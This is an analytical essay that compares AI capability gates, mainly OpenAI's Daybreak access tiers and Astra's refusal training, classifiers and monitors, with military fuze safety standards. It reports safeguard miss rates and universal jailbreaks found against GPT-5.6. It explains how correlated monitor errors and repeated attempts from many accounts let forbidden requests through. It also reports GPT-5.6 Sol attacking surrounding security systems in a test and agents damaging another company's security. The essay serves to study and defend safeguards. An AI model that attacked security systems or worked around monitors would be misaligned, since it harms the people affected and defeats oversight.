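The security key requirement is the condition most like a physical arming environment, because nobody can copy the key or meet the requirement with text. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set a deadline of 1 September for individual users to adopt a key. OpenAI later extended the deadline to 1 October for existing users, so some could keep their access without a key for another month.

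### What the access conditions leave unchecked

Nearly all these conditions concern who is asking, but whether an attack is legitimate depends on whether the target's owner has agreed to it. OpenAI allows Daybreak only on systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, but makes users responsible for staying within that limit, much as if a fuze armed because the crew declared that it had fired the shell.

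OpenAI backs the rule with a contract. If someone uses a customer's approved credentials in breach of the terms, the customer has to cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI. Some government bodies are exempt. The risk of a large bill may make customers more careful, but it does not block requests.

OpenAI acknowledges these limits. Its threat model for Astra includes stolen accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. Its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, warns that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

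OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. This suggests some people had gained access without a valid check. A security key would not have solved the problem, because it shows that the same person is still using the account but not who that person is.

### How much approval unlocks

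OpenAI tested its models on advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from the generation before Astra, completed 1.5 percent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red customers can use, completed 95.0 percent.

Blue has a much larger effect on less extreme work. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, it raised the completion rate from 2.4 to 92 percent for proof-of-concept attacks, and from 7.4 to 76.9 percent for simulated attacks on a customer's own defences. With Blue, the rate for the advanced requests was only 3.5 percent. By late November, however, Blue users could get fewer refusals on Astra only if their organisation also had approval for Red.

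In a fuze, releasing one lock does not weaken the other. Under Daybreak, however, OpenAI relaxes its checks on what users request once it is satisfied about who they are. A mistaken approval therefore weakens more than one layer of protection, though OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

### Safeguards that examine each conversation

People without special access can still use Astra, which has the dangerous abilities whether or not they have approval. To keep those abilities from them, OpenAI relies on safeguards that examine the conversation and the model's behaviour. Most of these apply to both hacking and biology:

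| Safeguard | What it examines | When it acts | If it misses something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request and its context | Before the model helps | The monitors may still block the answer |
| Activation classifiers | Patterns inside the model as it writes | During the answer, which they can pause | Other monitors may still block the answer |
| Topic classifiers | Whether the subject is a restricted field | During the conversation | The safety reasoner does not examine the content |
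| Safety reasoner | Which type of threat, if any, the answer presents | Before it allows the answer | The user gets the help |
| Account enforcement | An account's behaviour over time | Afterwards | The user can keep trying |
| Misalignment monitor | The model's own reasoning and actions | While the model works | An unauthorised action can continue |

OpenAI operates all of them. A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories, and the safety reasoner is a separate AI model that applies OpenAI's rules.

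To get prohibited help, a user has to get past both the refusal training and the monitors. Within the monitoring system, topic classifiers decide which content goes to the safety reasoner, so a dangerous answer gets through if all the classifiers miss it or if the reasoner misjudges it. To take invented figures, if the classifiers caught 95 percent of dangerous content and the reasoner caught 95 percent of what it received, together they would catch only about 90 percent. The reasoner can correct the classifiers' false alarms, but it has no chance to correct their misses because it never receives that content.

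Classifier safeguards also have the opposite default to a fuze, which stays locked until it senses a launch and produces a dud if its sensor fails to detect one. A classifier lets an answer through unless it detects danger, so a missed detection leaves the dangerous capability available. The interlock on GPT-6 Cyber avoids this problem by restricting access to the whole model, which removes the need to recognise each dangerous request.

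Account enforcement begins only after an account shows a suspicious pattern, such as repeated attempts to combine flaws into an attack. OpenAI can then review, restrict or ban the account. It also applies a stricter version of the refusal rules to accounts it considers higher risk. These measures can prevent later misuse, but only by accounts that OpenAI can still recognise.

The misalignment monitor guards against unauthorised actions by the model itself. It runs while the model works and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests from other companies' software, OpenAI cannot link the steps of a task, so the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop the work.

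### Biological and chemical misuse

OpenAI rates a model's biological danger as High if it could help a novice produce a known pathogen, and as Critical if it could help an expert create a new one. Astra scored below the Critical threshold in OpenAI's tests.

Members of the public can ask Astra about biology without passing a Daybreak-style identity check. The main protection is the combination of refusals, monitors and account bans. The monitors are stricter than the model's own refusals and also block some help with laboratory work with both peaceful and harmful uses.

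Researchers who need such help can apply through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme, which is open to organisations. OpenAI verifies the institution, reviews the intended use and monitors what happens afterwards. As in Daybreak, approval relaxes some restrictions but leaves the most dangerous kinds of help blocked.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that the same request is less likely to defeat both. This resembles the fuze designer's rule on independent features. Some evidence suggests that the second barrier helps. Experts tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 before adding activation classifiers, and sometimes got past the model's refusals. OpenAI reported that the safety reasoner identified the relevant attacks, and that the final safeguards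 blocked all the serious ones the testers had verified.

OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer than about sustained help, because it expects an attacker to need advice on many steps. Suppose a project needs 20 harmful answers and the safeguards miss 17.1 percent of such requests at random. The attacker would need about 117 attempts to get them, and about 97 refusals would give OpenAI many chances to notice the account. This reasoning fails if the attacker finds a wording that works every time or spreads the attempts over many accounts.

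### How often the safeguards fail

The 17.1 percent figure comes from SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested Astra with its safeguards on. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has separately published how often GPT-5.6's monitors missed misuse in a set of deliberately difficult cases.

| Test | Misuse missed | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards (SecureBio) | 33.8% | 1% |
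| Biology, Astra with safeguards (SecureBio) | 17.1% | 4.7% |
| Biology, GPT-5.6 monitors, difficult cases | 5.2% | Not given |
| Hacking, GPT-5.6 monitors, difficult cases | 19.4% | Not given |

Astra missed half as large a share of harmful requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, but refused almost five times as large a share of harmless ones. Fuze designers face the same trade-off when they add a lock, but a fuze with a reliability of 0.995 fails only 5 times in 1,000, whereas Astra refused 47 in 1,000 harmless requests in SecureBio's test.

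The miss rates are even further from the fuze limit of one failure in a million, but the two figures measure different things. The fuze limit covers everything that happens to an ordinary munition before launch, most of which is uneventful. The AI tests consist of requests that should trigger a safeguard, some of them unusually hard, so the share of all conversations in which misuse gets through must be far lower than the miss rates. SecureBio also noted in its earlier assessment that the answers safeguards let through can vary in risk.

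An average is also a poor guide to how well safeguards stop a determined attacker, who can search for the cases they miss. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied.

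OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10.0 percent of the tasks in a hacking test, which OpenAI reduced to zero. Yet the Institute found more universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected further work to reveal similar ones. Unlike real attackers, its testers could see the safety reasoner's thinking and the classifiers' labels for their requests.

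Astra resists known jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI tested the model without its monitors, and many of the jailbreaks came from programs designed to defeat earlier models. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that gave some help with attacks, and added protections against them.

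### The cost to legitimate users

Refusals of harmless biology requests have fallen sharply since early 2026. In OpenAI's tests of the models alone, GPT-5.4 refused about 30 percent of these requests, GPT-5.5 about 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1 percent. The rate rose slightly with Astra, to about 2 percent. Monitors can block requests that the models would answer, so these figures understate how often users' harmless requests are blocked.

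Security workers have more reason to complain. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have met high refusal rates on the most advanced models from several developers. Astra completes 2.4 percent of proof-of-concept attacks, so a defender without approval will almost always fail to get one. Before the release, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and that they might interrupt even work with no obvious connection to security.

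Some of these refusals are like a fuze that stays safe because it has not sensed a launch. OpenAI cannot tell an unapproved defender from an attacker who sends the same request, so a safeguard that refuses both is working as designed. Refusing an approved defender who has met every condition is the equivalent of a dud. Published completion rates do not cleanly separate the two kinds of refusal, because even approved users face limits on what they may do.

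### The objection from safety engineering

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to treating limits on AI capability as safety engineering. In their account, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, in a particular setting and to an agreed standard. AI developers instead ask what a model might be able to do and how people might misuse it. Khlaaf and West argue that these concerns are "not context- or safety-specific hazards or failure modes as traditionally defined".

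Khlaaf and West worry mainly about military use. If developers borrow terms such as "safety case", officials may believe an AI system has met the standards those terms normally imply. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. They accept, though, that systematic safety thinking can improve tests of capability.

The fuze standard partly supports their objection. MIL-STD-1316 protects people from accidents with a weapon but does not control who may use it. If an enemy captures a mortar and fires it, the fuze has worked correctly when it arms. Much of Daybreak controls who may use a capability, which makes it closer to a lock on an armoury than to a fuze.

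But even if a capability is not a failure mode, the gate that restricts it can fail. The gate's job is to keep the capability from anyone who does not meet the conditions, and engineers can measure how often it fails to do so. Khlaaf and West themselves reproduce a scale, the Safety Integrity Level, that rates how reliably a protective function works when needed. Its lowest level allows failure in 1 to 10 percent of cases. The biology monitors for GPT-5.6 missed 5.2 percent of the difficult test cases, which would put them within that level. The hacking monitors missed 19.4 percent, too many to reach it. A proper rating would need data from real use, but the comparison shows that established methods can apply to the gate.

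The Hugging Face incident also weakens Khlaaf and West's claim that concerns about AI systems acting on their own are speculative. Agents damaged another company's security during a test, which fits their definition of a safety failure. When OpenAI later recreated the test's conditions without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials, and Astra did so in none.

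Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why capability matters to an AI safety case. Traditional methods assume that engineers have specified what a system does and know how it can fail. But developers often discover an AI model's abilities only after training, and these can change when someone adjusts the model or gives it new tools. Lee and colleagues therefore include claims about capability in the safety case and update the case as the evidence changes.

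None of this resolves Khlaaf and West's complaint about who decides how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's test for releasing Astra was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is a judgement with no numerical limit. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. A fuze manufacturer, by contrast, has to convince an outside safety board that its design meets a limit of one failure in a million.

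## What would count as launch and safe separation for an AI capability?

Launch acceleration distinguishes a fired shell from a stored one better than any of the usual conditions on access to a dangerous AI capability distinguishes proper use from misuse. Proof that the user controls the system under test comes closest, but it works only for some kinds of hacking. Safe separation has a clearer counterpart in computer security, where it would mean the people at risk have installed fixes for known flaws. So far, developers are finding flaws much faster than anyone is fixing them.

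### Candidates for an arming environment

Fuze designers ask whether an arming condition could occur without a launch. Designers of an AI gate should similarly ask whether someone could meet its condition without a legitimate use. Their job is harder because some users will try to pass as legitimate customers, whereas nobody in a warehouse is trying to imitate a launch.

| Evidence | Unique to legitimate use? | What the gate senses | By accident | By pretence |
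|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | No | Words about the purpose | Possible, especially for an AI agent | Free |
| Verified identity | No | Documents, or a record that someone checked them | Unlikely | Needs a stolen or borrowed identity |
| Signed contract | No | A promise about future conduct | Unlikely | Easy, but with legal risk |
| Proof of control over the target | Largely, for live systems | The target itself | Very unlikely | Needs access to the target, or a copy of it |

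In Janow's terms, a typed statement of purpose is more like an event than an environment. A user can type "I have permission to test this network" without having permission, just as a cable can disconnect without a launch. The statement is weaker evidence than most events because it requires no physical action and comes from the person who benefits if the gate opens. It can also be false without being dishonest, since an AI agent that mistook a real company's servers for part of an exercise would describe its purpose as an exercise.

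An identity check provides better evidence, but of who the user is rather than what they are doing. A shell's serial number would be useless as an arming environment because it is the same in the crate and in flight. A verified name likewise stays the same whether its owner is testing a client's network or attacking a stranger's. The check does help the developer trace and ban people who misuse the model.

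A contract is also in force whatever the customer is doing. Unlike the irreversible launch commands that Fowler accepts as environments, a signature commits the customer to rules, not to any particular use.

The gate also tends to receive the results of these checks indirectly. An account setting that records "verified" has the same weakness as the bare voltages in Fowler's electronic fuze, because the gate reads the setting without examining the passport itself. A software fault could turn the setting on even if no one had checked a passport.

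### Proof of control

A developer could ask for evidence from the target instead. The user would name the system to be tested, and the gate would issue a long random code. The user would place the code somewhere that only the system's administrators can change, and the gate would check for it there. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, already use this method to confirm that an applicant controls a site.

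This condition meets several of Fowler's criteria. It comes from outside the conversation, the gate can check it directly, and a long random code will not appear on the right server by accident. It can last as long as the work does, like the airflow that turns a mortar fuze's turbine. If the gate kept checking, access would end when the owner removed the code.

Proof of control has two serious gaps. An intruder who has already broken into part of a system may be able to place the code, and so prove control without having permission. The larger gap is that an attacker can install a popular browser on a laptop, truthfully prove control of the laptop, and develop an attack there that works on everyone else's copy. Proof of control therefore suits tests of a particular live network, provided that the model's tools can reach only that network, but it reveals almost nothing about the purpose of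 research into widely used software.

Biology has no close equivalent, because a pathogen has no administrator who could post a code. The nearest substitute is a check on the laboratory, which again provides evidence of who is asking.

### Separation without distance

Arming delays protect the crew that fires the weapon. In most AI misuse, the user is in no danger and the victims may be on another continent, so distance from the user is irrelevant.

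Revision E of MIL-STD-1316 has broader wording that transfers better to AI. Designers calculate the failure rate up to safe separation or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". For a hacking capability, that point would come when software makers had fixed the flaws the model can find and users had installed the fixes.

A fixed delay in days is a poor measure of safe separation because fixes can be installed quickly or slowly. A simple timer would not have suited the M734 mortar fuze for the same reason, since mortar rounds travel at different speeds. A release rule based on the share of systems with the fixes installed would be closer to the fuze's turbine, which is driven by the round's movement through the air. Even that rule could mislead. The torpedo that sank USS Tang had run far enough to arm, but it had circled back to the submarine that fired it. Similarly,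 a high share of systems could have the fixes installed and still be unsafe if the fixes covered the flaws that were easy to count and missed the dangerous ones.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it did not release to the public. The aim, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), was to secure critical software before attackers had similar models. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws.

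Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard shows how far the fixes lag behind. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the November ones:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
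|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the list, even if no new reports arrived. That estimate is probably too high, because some reports are false alarms and many are recent. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, even if users have not installed it.

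VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), on a German technology site, explains the difference. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only findings that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, so both understate the scheme's benefits.

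VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that the head start worked. Defenders had the findings first during the period covered, so we can't infer from the number what attackers would have done with the same list.

How much protection the delay provides depends on who has to do the repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. That took more than 100 developers roughly two months, according to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). Pancake, a pseudonymous programmer, maintains the code-analysis program radare2 alone as a hobby. One night in October, 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner arrived in a single email. They were well documented, and pancake spotted no false positives. The project's policy is to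 publish and fix every known flaw within 24 hours.

Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. On average, a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch.

AI could shorten the queue by writing the patches too, but early results were poor. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models from mid-2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, try to patch six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, but the number of patches would be a poor measure of separation if some of them only looked complete.

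A head start also has to be repeated for each new generation of models. Earlier in the year, before the 372 reports, pancake used early access to OpenAI's Daybreak programme to find and fix flaws in radare2.

In May, Anthropic wrote that it would release models of this class once it had much stronger safeguards against misuse. It did not make the end of the delay depend on patching, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. The public had gained access to Claude Fable 5 by 12 June. The Brennan Center (2026) describes that model as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5.

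Early access for defenders therefore reduces exposure for software with a large paid team and automatic updates, but it mostly delays the hazard for a hobby project. In the meantime, it also creates a list of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

### Thirty days for the government

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners, and public release may come later still.

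Fuze standards set a minimum delay, but the order's thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with its wording. The order also does not make release depend on what the government finds, and it rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence.

The 30-day period is mainly useful for gathering evidence. The order provides for classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and lets the government help choose the partners who get early access. The period could also reduce exposure, because the order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. But while 30 days would cover the two weeks that an average serious flaw takes to patch, it is too short for a queue of thousands. The software industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so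 that users have time to update.

The government has had more power over releases than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without public rules, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

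Its complaint about secrecy is well founded. The administration finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text had not been published. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. The failure limits in MIL-STD-1316 are public, but outsiders have no comparable limit for judging the 12 days that GPT-5.6 spent in restricted release, so they cannot tell whether the wait produced evidence that affected the decision or only postponed the launch.

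### One hundred patients, then five hundred

A pilot program in Utah loosens physician oversight of an AI system after a set number of patients rather than a set period of time. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the system's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

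The first stage gathers evidence and also reduces patients' exposure to errors, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. Reviews done afterward protect later patients but may come too late for the patient who received the prescription. As a further safeguard, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments at every stage.

If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit would be 0.6 percent. That may be low enough for prescribing acne creams, but not for prescribing a drug that could kill. The evidence would also apply only to the system that produced it, much as a fuze's certificate covers one configuration in one application. If the company replaced the underlying model after the 300th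 patient, it ought to restart the count.

Counting patients is still better than counting days, since nobody would learn anything from a month with no patients. Requiring a low enough error rate before moving to the next stage would be better still. A similar scheme would be harder to justify for hacking or biology, where one serious failure among the first hundred users might do more damage than the trial could prevent.

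### Making a capability safe again

A weapon that arms but fails to fire endangers whoever finds it. In revision E, the Department of Defense therefore required that the firing energy in electrically fired fuzes drain within 30 minutes of a failure or the end of the fuze's arming life. Designers also had to protect the means of draining it against common-mode failures. The plans for revision F, as Janow presented them, replaced the 30-minute limit with a period "as short as practical" and extended the protection to single-point and common-cause failures.

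Northrop Grumman, which makes electronic fuzes, claims in *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* that once such a fuze loses power, it is "as safe as the day it left the factory". This is true only after the stored charge has gone. But the article's contrast with mechanical fuzes is important, because a mechanical fuze that has armed stays armed even if it is a dud.

Access to a model on the developer's own servers resembles the electronic fuze, because the developer can cut it off and the next request fails. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them are safer than permissions that last until someone revokes them, because revocation depends on a person noticing the problem. The fuze rule covers both failure and the end of working life. A good access programme would also cover both, by giving every permission an expiry date and suspending access immediately when a check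 turns out to be faulty.

The June export controls showed that a government can force this on a very large scale, but also that such a measure can be blunt. The Brennan Center describes the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the whole public lost access. The models returned on 1 July (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

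Revoking access does not recover what users have already obtained. Someone who lost access on 12 June kept any attack code they had saved. Such code gradually becomes less dangerous as users install patches for the flaws it exploits, but instructions for making a pathogen don't become less dangerous in this way.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the hardest case. Once people have downloaded them, they can run the model on their own machines, where their access doesn't expire and the developer can't switch the model off. Revision E requires features that help bomb-disposal teams make a fuze safe, even if the fuze is designed to disable itself. Nobody can do the same for released weights, because nobody can find every copy. A developer therefore has to complete any delay for patching or testing before publishing them.

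## Do the gate conditions on an AI capability fail independently?

Safeguards that rely on language models often miss the same cases, so a gate that combines several of them fails more often than it would if they failed independently. Conditions that work in different ways, such as a fixed rule and a model's judgement, fail more independently as long as nobody is trying to defeat them. But an attacker can search for a request that passes every condition, and a thief who copies the model avoids nearly all of them.

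### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. The reasoning, as with two locks in a fuze, was that versions that fail independently will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of the independence assumption.

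Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that reads radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every version. All 27 then ran on the same million cases. A reference program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

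Six versions never failed, and 17 others were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software research, calculates that this would have happened on only about 127 tests if the versions had failed independently.

The gap is much wider for larger groups. If versions with the same failure rates had failed independently, there would probably have been no tests on which three or more failed. There were 704, including two on which eight versions failed. Multiplying the failure rates therefore underestimated the number of tests on which two or more versions failed by a factor of about ten, and the number on which three or more failed by a factor of more than a thousand.

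The shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved versions from both universities, so the students can't simply have picked them up from the same teachers.

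Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. They had tested one small problem, and most of their programmers had less than a year of work experience. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more of the 48 failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

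Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, although Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity in it that explained their students' mistakes. An AI gate could have the same problem. If two monitors apply the same written policy and it has a gap, both will let the same requests through, even if they work differently.

Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures in the million tests, from 387 for single programs to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average for the groups would have been below one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortfall with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less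 than 30 percent when one model had written all three.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

OpenAI relies on one AI model to refuse dangerous requests and on others to monitor its answers. The monitors add protection only to the extent that they detect dangerous answers the first model should have refused to give.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same developer agreed more often in their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

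Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it describes how similar their mistakes are, but not how often both are wrong on the same question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, so they counted only agreement beyond what accuracy alone produces. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

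Both studies used exam questions, and a monitor that looks for dangerous requests may behave differently. If the trend does carry over, newer models would make each check more accurate but the checks less independent. A formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for pairs of models gives the combined effect:

*P*(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

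Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If two independent checks each miss 5 percent of cases, their joint miss rate is 0.25 percent. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 1.7 percent, nearly seven times as high. When the error rates are equal and small, the result is almost the same as in the beta-factor model, with *ρ* in place of *β*.

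Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models to judge whether statements were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false statement. In one of two attempts to make the pairs more independent, they used small classifiers to read the models' internal activity instead of relying on written answers. This reduced shared errors from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of the false statements, but only because the classifiers were more accurate than the written answers. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated.

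The other was to pair models from different families. In one version of the test, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another version, shared errors rose slightly. Buying a second monitor from another company may therefore add little independence, and a developer would do better to measure how often the two monitors err together than to rely on their coming from different companies.

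Results for pairs can also be misleading when a gate has three or more conditions. Suppose three conditions each let through half of all forbidden requests, and any two of them do so independently. If all three were independent together, an eighth of forbidden requests would pass the whole gate. But if the third condition lets through exactly the requests on which the other two agree, a quarter would pass, and if it lets through only those on which the other two disagree, none would. Testing the conditions in pairs would give the same results in all three cases.

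Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this limit in general and measures its effect. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), about two and a half times the share that their pairwise correlations predicted, though the exact ratio is uncertain with so few problems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

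### Training methods with the same weaknesses

A developer can also combine several alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven of these techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in the model's abilities, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and AI systems that collude.

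Three of the techniques fit easily into the way developers already train models. One trains a model on ratings from people, another on ratings from another AI, and the third on guidance from a weaker model. In Dung and Mai's analysis, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the two that depend on AI supervision are also vulnerable to collusion. Using all three would therefore add much less protection than using three techniques that fail independently.

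Dung and Mai found that debate and representation engineering make a better combination. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only weakness the two clearly share is that a model may apply its training in dangerous ways in new situations. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. Fuze designers make a similar choice when they require a second lock that responds to a different environment, rather than a better copy of the first lock.

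Dung and Mai's analysis, which they call exploratory, has serious limits. They reasoned about each technique without testing it. Their table records whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition, not how likely it is to fail, so it can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate. The table also conflicts with their text in places. For example, it lists iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write that the technique may be prone to both.

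Dung and Mai's analysis applies mainly to the model's own refusals. It leaves out monitoring and governance controls, which make up most of the conditions OpenAI sets, and this is its most important limit for an AI gate.

### When someone is trying to get through

Fuze rules guard mainly against accidents, such as a shell falling off a truck. An AI gate has to deal with people who change their approach when an attempt fails, and who can try thousands of times with little effort.

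Suppose a gate has three conditions, and 5 percent of forbidden attempts pass each one. If the conditions are independent, the share that passes all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125 percent. Now suppose that an attempt that passes the first condition has a 50 percent chance of passing each of the others, perhaps because a story that convinces one monitor tends to convince the next. The share becomes

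0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

or 1.25 percent, which is a hundred times higher. The table gives the chance of at least one success, assuming that each attempt is independent of the others:

| Number of attempts | Independent conditions | Dependent conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 71% | Almost 100% |

Even with fully independent conditions, someone who can make 10,000 attempts will probably succeed. To keep their overall chance of success to 1 percent, the gate could let through only about one attempt in a million. This is also the fuze limit, but here it applies to deliberate attempts. Three independent conditions would each have to stop 99 percent of attempts to meet it.

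Limiting the number of attempts helps as much as adding a condition. If a developer bans each account after 20 failures, a person with one account has a 0.25 percent chance of getting past independent conditions. With 500 accounts, that person gets 10,000 attempts. Identity checks help because they make extra accounts harder to get.

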